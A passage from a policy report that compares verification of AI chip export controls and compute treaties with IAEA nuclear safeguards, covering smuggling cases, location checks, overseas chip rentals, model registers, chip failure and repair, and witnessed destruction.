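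Matching would have worked better in the Texas case. The smugglers allegedly claimed that some chips were for customers in Taiwan or Thailand, and those customers could not have confirmed receiving them. Matching can also work backwards from a chip found in the wrong place. After a server with banned Nvidia chips was found in Shanghai, its Taiwanese maker, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the machine to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026). Fortune (2025) reports that US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some suspicious shipments. These devices can reveal an undeclared last leg while it is happening.

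The physical count was the decisive check for Company-1, because its books listed servers in its warehouses that were no longer there. But the dummies carried serial numbers, so an auditor who only read labels would have found nothing missing. Plugging in one server would have exposed the substitution if every server in the room was a dummy. If only one in ten was, testing 29 at random would have given a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

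Electricity use was another clue, and an easier one to check. At the price used above, $2.5 billion would buy 80,000 H100s, which need about 104 megawatts, as much as about 95,000 American homes. Even at half that figure, a company using its servers would have had an enormous electricity bill. Servers that sit in boxes for months are also suspicious, because their owner earns nothing from them. The false leases were presumably meant to answer such questions, and a visit to the leased building would have tested them.

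Who does the checking also matters. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports that a Supermicro auditor who should have been at one inspection was being entertained elsewhere at Company-1's expense. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, do not work for a seller whose sales depend on the result. Surprise visits would also have made the dummy servers harder to use, because someone had to unpack and label them beforehand.

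Since November 2026, the United States has required a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. This lets officials examine the buyer before the sale. But their examination would still rely on documents, and Company-1's were allegedly false.

### What a signal delay can prove

Physical counts take time and people, so CSET studied whether regulators could check the location of chips remotely. It compared physical, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation. It required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification met all four criteria.

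The ping-based method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random message to sign with its secret key, as an inspector might on site, and measures how long the reply takes. The chip can then be no farther away than

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2.

Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, or about 200 km in a glass fibre. If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after contacting it, the chip is within 600 km even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light, and more realistically within 400 km. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away, would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China.

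A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner, so a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes this as the method's main advantage over GPS, which is more precise but easier to falsify. However, a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away. A reply after 20 milliseconds might come from Hainan, or from a chip in Singapore on a congested network. Regulators can treat it as a reason to investigate, but not as evidence of diversion.

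CSET estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond in a fibre can cause an error of that size. Verification this accurate can show whether a chip is in Singapore or Shanghai, but not which of two nearby data centers it is in. An IAEA-style account needs to record which building each chip is in.

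CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the remote method in any of them. IAPS also judged that a software-only version of the remote method would be feasible and relatively cheap. Physical inspections are still useful for following up on what the remote checks detect.

### How location checks fail

The most serious weakness is that someone might extract the secret key. A device in Singapore could then answer promptly while the chip runs in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying a chip by physical peculiarities that are harder to copy than a key. The method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, though only in small tests.

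A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not respond. Some of these chips are in storage or broken, so a missing response is weak evidence of smuggling unless the rules require every chip to report by a certain date. Such a deadline would have made the Supermicro scheme much harder to hide. Swapping stickers would not have helped the smugglers, because the landmark queries the chip itself and a dummy server has no chip. If each server had been required to report once a month, thousands would have been overdue by late June 2025, about two months before the August audit.

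Even accurate location tracking doesn't show who is using a chip or for what. A critic of tracking at Tech Policy Press points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a fair objection to relying on location alone, which can reveal what nuclear safeguards call diversion but not what they call misuse.

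Location checks therefore complement a physical count. They can cover the months between inspections and show inspectors which sites to visit. The count includes offline chips and confirms which building the chips are in.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In 2025, Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. It covered more than 100,000 data-center chips at the end of November 2026, according to Voltgrid News. That is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years. The tool relies on signed reports, which work only on the recent Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The chip types named in the Supermicro case include the B200, which is a Blackwell chip, and the H100 and H200, which are older.

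So far the tool has been voluntary, which limits what it can catch, because a smuggler has no reason to install it. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. It did not say when the requirement would start or what would happen to companies that refused. Three days later, Huang (2026) conceded in a written statement to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that no company could stop smuggling alone.

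The Chip Security Act would legally require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and Congress was still considering it at the end of November 2026. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms, which might include regular location checks, before export. It would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion.

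The Center for AI Safety, an American organisation that campaigns for the bill, responds to worries about surveillance by stressing that companies would keep the location data and alert the authorities only when they had such evidence. That protects customers' privacy, but it lets firms that profit from the sales decide first whether the evidence warrants a report. At Supermicro, compliance staff had evidence that something was wrong, and senior colleagues allegedly overruled them. A stronger version would let the Commerce Department check a random sample of the data.

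### When the state is the one cheating

All these cases involve firms and brokers who evade one country's export rules. IAEA safeguards are designed for the harder problem of a state that may itself divert nuclear material and use its officials to hide it.

In the Texas case, American agents could enter an American warehouse, detain the goods and question an employee who agreed to cooperate. Inspectors could not count on such help from a government that was hiding its own chips. That government could also issue genuine customs papers for false shipments, and it would have far more money and expertise to extract keys from chips than a smuggler would. Governments may also refuse the checks. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) describes how China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia in July 2025 over claims that its chips had location tracking and a remote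 off switch.

A state could also hide the movement of chips more easily than smugglers can. Smugglers have to move chips across a border, often over thousands of kilometres, and signal delays can reveal that. A state could move chips from a declared data centre to a secret one 10 km away with no visible change in the delays.

The motive would also be different. Chinese buyers turn to smugglers because they cannot legally buy the chips they want. Most would have no reason to do so under an agreement that let China own such chips as long as it declared them. The estimate of 450,000 chips shows how easily hardware can go missing from commercial records, but it is a poor guide to how many chips a government would hide from inspectors.

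## Restricted companies renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use chips without smuggling them by renting them in another country over the internet. No chip count would reveal the rental. Until November 2026, such rentals were generally regarded as legal because US export rules covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

### Chips rented in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand

Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling, has a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The chips were in a data center owned by the Malaysian group YTL in Johor, the state next to Singapore. Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary, financed Speedmatrix, according to company filings that Reuters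 reviewed for AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

Malaysian officials had made routine visits to data centers that Speedmatrix occupied. On such a visit, officials can confirm that the chips are there, but they can't tell by looking at a rack who is using it. The United States has since blacklisted Speedmatrix, Apex and five other companies, and Malaysia's investment authority is advising data centers not to serve them.

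AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report on Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power. Its Chinese customers include ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent, which is due to get access to 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, the 6,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in five days and 10²⁶ in 16 months. GB300s are much faster, so the real times would be shorter.

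The evidence from Thailand is weaker. After the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, a senior White House official accused the company of remotely using Nvidia's best chips through a third party in Thailand. The official did not name the third party, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### What the November 2026 rule requires

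The US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to give the department authority over remote access, but by mid-November the Senate had not acted on the bill.

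The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), avoids the problem by regulating the chips instead of the cloud service. Since 19 November, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips has needed a licence if they know the chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that supplies "significant" computing power to a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

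The requirement also applies if a data center takes on such a customer after it has bought the chips. The owner, operator or other party making the transfer must then apply for the licence. Data centers that already had such customers got 90 days, until 17 February 2027. Officials decide case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule's assertions about whether earlier rentals were legal are contestable.

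"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that US export rules use for chips:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. It limits capacity, regardless of how long the customer uses the chips. Renting 800 H100s for an afternoon would exceed it, but renting 700 for a year would not, though they could perform nearly 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. That is about nine times the limit in the 2025 draft treaty and enough to train DeepSeek-V3 almost three times. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same 700 chips more than 11 years, so the threshold makes more sense as a barrier to the very largest training runs.

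To stop companies from splitting their rentals, the rule adds up capacity across "linked" data centers, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers and use its own software to make the ten sites work together. It is unclear whether those sites would count as linked.

Commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user, are exempt. BIS does not consider them a comparable security threat.

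The same rule created the licence requirement for chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt as long as the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

Data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters must also investigate their customers, including whether those customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from a restricted country. US export regulations generally require companies to keep transaction records for five years. If a country tolerates evasion, the department may restrict imports from it or tighten its access to chips.

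*B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes the head of Liquid Compute, who says that some data centers in Asia are already looking for other customers in the United States. This search is stronger evidence that the rule works than falling rents are, since new capacity would also lower rents.

### What an inspector could learn from the records

Suppose an inspector visits a data center in Johor with 10,000 chips. The contracts cover 8,000 and the operator reports 500 as idle, so it has to explain who is using the other 1,500. This balance is useful and requires no access to anyone's code, but it relies on the contracts being complete and true.

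| Question | Useful records | What the inspector has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Are the chips there? | Delivery papers and a physical count | Very little, if the inspector also tests a sample |
| How many does each customer use? | Contracts, bills and access settings | That idle chips really are idle |
| Who is the customer? | Company registers and payments | That it has no hidden owner and does not resell |
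| What are the chips doing? | The customer's own description | Almost everything |

A customer's name may not reveal its parent company. In Norway, ByteDance got access to more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through its Singapore subsidiary, Spring (SG). *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that Spring provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for an American stock listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

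The rule's ultimate-parent test covers a subsidiary like Spring, and an inspector with a company register could probably apply it. A chain of resellers is harder to trace, because the landlord may know only the first reseller. The rule also covers indirect access, but the seller or landlord needs a licence only if it knows about the final customer.

The recommender exemption depends even more on trust. ByteDance clearly needs recommender systems, but it also develops language models. If it rented chips for TikTok and used them at night to train a language model, the contract, the bill and the chip count would not change. Software that only detects training would not be enough to identify the misuse, because developers also train recommender systems. An inspector would need the more detailed workload checks that Baker and colleagues propose.

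### Plutonium has to leave the reactor

The accounts also balance in the IAEA's example of misuse, in which an operator irradiates undeclared uranium targets in a safeguarded reactor, but the operator does not yet have anything usable in a bomb. Somebody has to take the targets out, move them in heavy shielding, dissolve them and separate the plutonium. At the 1 percent plutonium content typical of spent fuel, 8 kg of plutonium is spread through 800 kg of dangerously radioactive material. A shorter irradiation leaves less plutonium per kilogram, so the operator would have to move more material. Cameras at the reactor may record the transfer, and the separation plant may leave traces that inspectors can find.

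A trained model gives inspectors far fewer opportunities. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Stored at one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive or can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about nine minutes. The recipient can use the file without further processing, given enough chips to run it, and can make unlimited copies.

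Someone can even pass on much of a model's ability without sending the file, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples, most of them written with its R1 model, to improve smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. If a sample averages 5,000 tokens (word fragments), that is 4 billion tokens, or roughly 16 gigabytes of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass with a model of 32 billion parameters needs

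6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Sixteen H100s could do this in about a day and a half, and the draft treaty would not require a report. The comparison makes distillation look somewhat better than it is, because the smaller models had already been through compute-intensive initial training and did not match R1 at everything. Still, a complete account of the original training run would not show where its results ended up.

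### Does misuse have to be caught while it happens?

Nuclear inspectors can sometimes prove misuse years later. In 1992, IAEA samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. Material from earlier years was still there to analyse. The plutonium itself also remains, so a government can surrender it and inspectors can check the amount against the reactor's history.

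With chips, inspectors can detect a finished training run only from records made during it, and detection cannot undo the result. A government can order a company to delete a model, but no inspector can prove that the last copy is gone. If an agreement is meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing, inspectors therefore have to catch the run while it is in progress.

Inspectors also have to catch a forbidden training run early. A developer with 100,000 H100s would need 29 days for a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If inspectors stopped it on day 26, only a tenth of the work would remain. Developers normally save copies of a model during training, so this one could send the latest copy elsewhere, where 10,000 H100s could finish the run in another 29 days.

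Late detection can still deter companies. A company that expects to lose access to chips may decide the model is not worth training, particularly if it needs those same chips to serve customers. This threat is credible against a company renting in Johor, since the provider can cut it off the same day. It would be much weaker against a government with its own data centers.

### Accounting for model files

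If the accounts covered models as well as chips, the MUF equation would not detect secret copies, because copying a file leaves the original in place. If a developer has one registered model at the start of the year, secretly sends a copy abroad and still has the original at the end of the year, the material unaccounted for is zero.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced an export control on the unpublished parameters of certain advanced models. The government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule abolished it. Such a control requires honest companies to protect their model files, but it does little to stop a company that wants to send its own model to its own engineers.

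A register of models could help inspectors more with tracing where a model came from than with finding where it is. Each developer would declare its models and the training behind them. Inspectors would then choose a model running on declared chips and ask for its history. If the declared training could not have produced the model, somebody must have trained it on undeclared chips or misused declared ones.

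Inspectors could match an unchanged model to its registered file by computing a short code from the file's contents and comparing it with the register. Altering a single parameter changes the code, so to be sure about an altered model, they would have to re-run parts of the claimed training using intermediate copies saved during training. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) suggests that software built into chips could record snapshots of a model's parameters, or merely whether training has passed a threshold, without collecting the training data.

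A register would not reveal a model that runs only on secret chips, but it would make a forbidden model less profitable, because its owner could not safely offer it to millions of customers from declared data centers. The lost profit matters to a company, though perhaps not to an army.

### Which route would a state choose?

A state that hosts its own chips can order the operator to cooperate, and it has no foreign provider to deceive. Misusing the chips would be easier for it than diverting them, because it would only have to give the operator a different program to run. To divert them, it would have to remove working chips, leave convincing substitutes, and install the chips in a secret building with enough power and cooling.

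Small-scale misuse is also harder to detect than small-scale removal. A state might want to use 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips for a year, enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it removes them, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95 percent chance of noticing. If it leaves them in place, it uses 1 percent of the site's chip-hours, and inspectors have only about a 26 percent chance of noticing when the compute account has a standard error of 1 percent and they accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

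The advantage mostly disappears with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would need about 8,000 of the chips for the year, and an account with the same error would almost certainly show the gap. The state could shrink the gap by spreading the work over many sites, but more operators would know about it with each added site.

Once a state has diverted chips to a secret building, it can use them for one run after another, whereas a state that relies on misuse has to evade the inspectors every time. A state that wanted a single model would probably choose misuse, but one planning a long program might accept the trouble of moving the chips.

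The two routes can also replace each other. AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies hurried to reserve capacity abroad as Washington prepared to restrict remote access, and that two people familiar with the market told Reuters that traders in China had begun stockpiling smuggled chips. This evidence is anecdotal, but the same logic applies to states. If inspectors monitored workloads well but counted chips badly, diversion would become the easier route. At present, methods for counting chips are far more mature than methods for checking what the chips do, so a state with its own data centers would be more likely to succeed through misuse.

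## Failed, repaired and retired chips

Counting chips is easier than checking what they do, but some listed chips will always be broken. Every failure gives a data-center operator a legitimate reason to remove hardware from the site and take its serial number off the inventory.

### How many chips fail

When Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 language model on up to 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes 148 of these interruptions to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' high-bandwidth memory, together just over half. The paper gives the share for faulty chips as 30.1 percent, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3 percent. The percentage is probably wrong, because the counts add up to 419 but the printed percentages add up to only about 95. An auditor of chip records would probably spend a lot of time on errors like this.

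If Meta had replaced a chip after each of the 220 faults, the annual replacement rate at that pace would have been about 9 percent. Meta probably replaced fewer, since many faults clear after a reset and one bad chip can interrupt a run several times.

Failures were less frequent in a newer log. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a Meta training job on about 32,000 chips. Faults in the processors and their high-bandwidth memory caused 30 percent of the interruptions. With eight chips to a server, the number of these faults in a year would equal about 3.2 percent of the chips. But Meta lowered the interruption rate partly by removing malfunctioning chips from service early, which doesn't necessarily reduce the number of chips that leave the racks.

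The rate for larger sites is uncertain. At 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, a site with 100,000 chips would have one every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues estimate one every 18 minutes for a site that size. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes. If chip faults still caused the same share of interruptions, one interruption every 18 minutes would put the yearly rate of chip faults back at about 9 percent.

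Other figures are harder to convert into counts of failed chips. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor, but these rates cover hardware in general. According to Warranty Week's *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026), Nvidia's warranty claims rose from $81 million in 2024 to $894 million in 2025. Even in the last quarter, claims were only 0.9 percent of product sales. That percentage understates the failure rate when sales are growing quickly, because it divides claims on older chips by the much larger sales of new ones.

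The table shows the effect of different replacement rates at a site with 100,000 H100s. The last two columns give the share of reported failures that would have to be false to hide 80 chips, enough to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, or 960 chips, enough to do so in a month.

| Replaced each year | Chips leaving the racks | Per week | False reports to hide 80 | False reports to hide 960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
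| 1% | 1,000 | 19 | 8% | 96% |
| 3% | 3,000 | 58 | 3% | 32% |
| 9% | 9,000 | 173 | 1% | 11% |

Hiding 80 chips would not distort the failure statistics enough for anyone to notice, but hiding 960 probably would, unless the site's hardware was very unreliable.

Spare chips could also be used for cheating. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied a system with 1,168 Nvidia chips over 855 days and projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cover failures. A site with 100,000 chips could therefore justify keeping 5,000 to 20,000 working chips idle. Five thousand H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in six days while still in their racks, so a chip-hour account has to include the spares.

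Chips may also wait a long time for repair. In a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators described in *SIGMA* (2025), availability rose from 86.3 percent in the first month to 98.3 percent in the last, and repair times depended mainly on outside servicing schedules. At the same rates, a site with 100,000 chips would have 13,700 out of service in the first month and 1,700 in the last. The books therefore need an entry for chips under repair, with the workshop's name and a return deadline for each chip.

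### What an unexplained chip means

Counting chips involves none of the measurement error that makes some material unaccounted for (MUF) inevitable at a plutonium plant. If a chip is missing, somebody made a clerical mistake, scrapped it or returned it to the maker without recording it, or took it.

Returning chips to the maker can create discrepancies that a total count misses. Suppose Nvidia replaces a faulty chip with one that has a different serial number, and the operator records neither the return nor the replacement. The books list 100,000 chips and the racks hold 100,000, so material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero, even though one listed chip is missing and one installed chip is unlisted. An operator could hide a diversion the same way, by putting an undeclared chip in the empty slot. Inspectors should therefore compare serial numbers as well as totals, and count a missing chip and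 an unlisted chip as two separate discrepancies.

Nuclear accountants use separate ledger entries for the different ways material can enter or leave the accounts. Chip accounts could copy several of them.

| Nuclear entry | What it covers | Counterpart for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Measured discard | Material disposed of so that it has no further nuclear use | A chip destroyed in front of a witness |
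| Retained waste | Material that is unrecoverable for now and stays in storage | A failed chip in a sealed store |
| Other loss | Accidental loss or theft | A chip lost in a fire or reported stolen |
| Accidental gain | Material that turns up unexpectedly | A chip that is on no list |
| Exemption | Small or specialised holdings, at the state's request | A few chips in a laboratory |

The IAEA also requires every correction to identify the earlier entry it changes. The same rule for chips would stop a data-center operator from quietly rewriting last year's records when a chip turns out to be missing.

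Overstating discards is a recognised way to conceal the diversion of nuclear material, and the equivalent for AI compute is reporting working chips as broken. Inspectors could ask to see a random sample of the chips reported as failed. If 80 of 5,000 reported failures were false and the operator could not produce those chips, a sample of about 184 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If 960 were false, a sample of 16 would be enough. The operator would have to keep failed chips until the next inspection, or the maker would have to confirm each one it received.

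### When to open an inquiry

In principle, every missing chip deserves an explanation, but a full investigation of each would be out of proportion. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, an inspectorate could use this rule:

- Any serial number that does not match starts a query, and the operator has 30 days to produce the chip or documents that explain its absence.
- If more than 16 H100-equivalents from one year remain unexplained, inspectors open an inquiry and count the whole site.
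- Inspectors also add up how long each unexplained chip has been missing. When the total reaches 80 chip-years, they report a possible diversion to the member governments.

The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 chips unmonitored. H100s need 80 chip-years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, whether 80 chips run for one year or 20 run for four.

A theft of 320 chips at once would exceed the annual limit at the next count, though perhaps too late to stop a forbidden run. Protracted diversion, where chips are stolen a few at a time, is harder to detect. The IAEA can add up the material unaccounted for (MUF) over several accounting periods, and for chips the running total needs to cover several years because a stolen chip keeps computing.

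Suppose an operator takes 16 chips at the start of every year and never exceeds the annual limit. The missing chips accumulate 16 chip-years after one year, 48 after two and 96 after three, so they reach the alarm threshold of 80 chip-years after about two years and eight months. If inspectors only counted missing chips, they would not reach 80 until the start of the fifth year. By then the chips could have performed 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the limit. Inspectors would also need totals for each company and country, since somebody with ten sites could take 16 chips from each.

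The rule is hard for honest operators to meet. If a site with 100,000 chips loses track of ten a year on average, it will lose track of more than 16 by chance in only about 3 years out of 100. But losing ten a year would bring the site to the alarm level of 80 chip-years in the middle of the fourth year, even if all the chips had been thrown away. To stay below the alarm for five years, the site could lose track of no more than five chips a year, or one in 20,000.

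Missing chips do not cancel out over the years as random measurement errors at a plutonium plant do, so the running total falls only when somebody finds a chip or proves what happened to it. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the alarm threshold could be set at 8,000 chip-years, which would allow the same site to lose more than 500 chips a year. Ordinary stock control might be enough to keep losses within that allowance.

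### How nuclear safeguards end

The IAEA can stop tracking nuclear material when it has been consumed, has been diluted until it is unusable for any relevant nuclear activity, or has become "practicably irrecoverable". The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Radioactive Waste Management Programmes* (2025) defines material as practicably irrecoverable when making similar material from scratch is cheaper than recovering it from the waste.

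The agency is willing to release less material from safeguards when the material is easier to recover. Loose waste has the strictest limits, including a cap on the total for the whole state. Waste mixed into cement or melted into glass may contain more material. The state normally has to tell the agency where this treated waste is, report any later move, give advance notice of any plan to recover the material, and put it back under safeguards before recovery starts.

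Hard choices remain about how difficult recovery has to be. In 2016, experts advising the IAEA recommended that getting plutonium or enriched uranium out of waste should take ten times the effort of producing similar material from ore. Hogue, Moran and colleagues, in *Algorithm for Establishing Safeguards Termination Concentration Limits*, propose a formula that makes the permitted concentration proportional to the effort of recovery and to the significant quantity. They start from ore with 1,000 grams of uranium per tonne. For the same effort, the limit for plutonium would be

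1,000 × 8 kg ÷ 10,000 kg = 0.8 grams per tonne,

because 8 kg of plutonium matters as much as 10 tonnes of natural uranium. A tenfold margin would cut this to 0.08 grams.

Their estimates also show that a treatment can look thorough but do little to make recovery harder. Recovery takes five steps, from opening the container to producing a pure oxide. Encasing the waste in cement doubles the effort of the first step but leaves the other four unchanged.

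Retained waste, by contrast, stays under safeguards. The operator no longer lists it in the regular inventory, but must add it back, at the amount originally recorded, before processing it or moving it to another material balance area. A sealed store of broken chips could work the same way. Inspectors would check the seal, and the operator would restore a chip's serial number to the active list before sending the chip for repair.

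Consumption and dilution have no useful counterpart for chips, because computing does not use up a chip and mixing it with other chips does not weaken it. A chip could therefore leave the accounts only if it became irrecoverable or was exempted.

### Repairing banned chips in China

Failed chips can often be repaired. A Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), describes about a dozen small companies that repair Nvidia chips the United States does not allow China to buy. They mostly work on H100s, some of which have been running around the clock for years. One company said it repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room for 256 servers. Another said it could repair up to 200 a month. At full capacity, these two could return 960 chips to service in about six weeks.

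The first company charged $1,400 to $2,800 to repair each chip. The H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US rules, cost more than $17,000 per chip when sold in an eight-chip server. Repair therefore cost at most about a sixth as much as the legal substitute. These chips were recoverable by the IAEA's economic test. A cheat who could not buy new chips would be willing to pay much more for repairs.

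Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without its approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The company has an interest in saying so, and the repairers have an interest in exaggerating their capacity. But a dozen companies would be unlikely to stay in this business if the repaired chips did not work.

Whether a chip can be repaired depends on which part failed. The Chinese workshops diagnose and repair memory faults and replace broken parts. In the newer Meta log, high-bandwidth memory caused 155 interruptions and faulty processors caused 50, which suggests that many failed chips still contain a good die. Cui and colleagues instead found memory to be more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the chip's hardware. They counted errors on older chips, while Meta counted interruptions to a training run, so the two results may not conflict. Neither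 result justifies treating a failed chip as scrap without inspecting it.

Nvidia usually replaces a chip that fails under warranty, which normally lasts three years. Its service centers would also have to keep accounts, because a chip sent to them may leave repaired, leave in pieces or stay there. If a workshop can move a working die to another circuit board, the board's serial number doesn't reliably identify the chip, so the accounts should track the die.

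### Watching a chip being destroyed

An operator could permanently remove a chip from the accounts by destroying it in front of an inspector. Companies that dispose of old computers commonly shred hard drives and issue certificates listing the serial numbers. But a certificate from a contractor the operator pays would be weak evidence that a chip was destroyed, for the same reason that a friendly auditor's report was weak evidence in the Supermicro case.

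The inspector would first have to confirm that the object is the declared chip. A working chip can sign a random message with its secret key, but a dead one may not respond. An operator could therefore put the label of a working H100 on a worthless board, have the board shredded and keep the H100. To prevent this, the operator could photograph each chip's markings at installation. Inspectors could also open a random sample of dead chips and compare the dies with the published layout. Failed chips could also go straight into the sealed store, before anyone has time to prepare a substitute.

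Destruction then has to damage the parts that are hardest to replace. Cutting off the connectors or smashing the circuit board would be reversible, like encasing waste in cement, because a repairer could mount the die on another board. Breaking the die makes the processor irrecoverable, since nobody can rejoin billions of circuits and only an advanced foundry can make a new die. The shredder should therefore produce pieces much smaller than the die, and the inspector should watch every chip go in.

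The memory stacks need the same treatment if the accounts cover high-bandwidth memory. Memory prices quadrupled between mid-2025 and early 2026, according to Warranty Week, so thieves would have a reason to salvage memory of any kind. Finally, the registry would have to cancel the chip's secret key, in case somebody had extracted it.

The work would be manageable. At two minutes per chip, an inspector could watch the destruction of 5,000 chips in about 21 working days, spread over a few visits a year. The greater drawback would be losing chips that could be repaired and faulty ones that the maker wants to study. Destruction makes most sense for chips that nobody wants to repair, while the rest can go to another owner whose chips are also accounted for.

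### Should old chips be exempt?

Operators replace many chips that still work because newer ones do more computing for the same electricity. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cites a Financial Times report that a server with eight A100s rented for about $6 an hour in China and $10 in the United States. The H100 had already succeeded the A100 by then. At the Chinese price, each A100 earned 75 cents an hour, so a repair costing $1,400 to $2,800 would pay for itself in about 11 to 22 weeks of continuous rental, before electricity and other costs. Rents have changed since then, but at these rates a chip can remain useful well after its successor appears.

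Large numbers of old chips can also matter for a treaty. An A100 is roughly a third as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, but a company that retired 100,000 A100s would release enough computing power to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day, or 10²⁶ in about three months. An exemption based on how an old chip compares with the newest one would not account for this. It would be better to compare old chips with the compute needed for a dangerous model. If that requirement falls threefold a year, an old chip becomes more useful to someone cheating on the treaty as it ages.

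If performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.6 a year, a secret cluster of five-year-old chips needs about ten times as much power as a cluster of new chips with the same output. The older cluster is therefore more expensive to run and easier to find, so inspectors could reasonably count old chips less often than new ones.

The IAEA's exemption rules suggest a way to release some of them completely. A state may request exemption for nuclear material only up to fixed limits, and the material comes back under safeguards if it is to be processed or stored with safeguarded material. For chips, the limit could apply to the combined computing power of all exempt chips in a country, and a chip would lose its exemption if it joined a larger cluster.

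With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a national allowance of 80 H100-equivalents would cover only about 250 A100s, too few for even a modest second-hand market. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the allowance could be 8,000 H100-equivalents, or about 25,000 A100s. Universities and small companies could then buy retired chips without joining the accounting system, as long as someone tracked the national total.

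## Japan's national accounting system and a national chip registry

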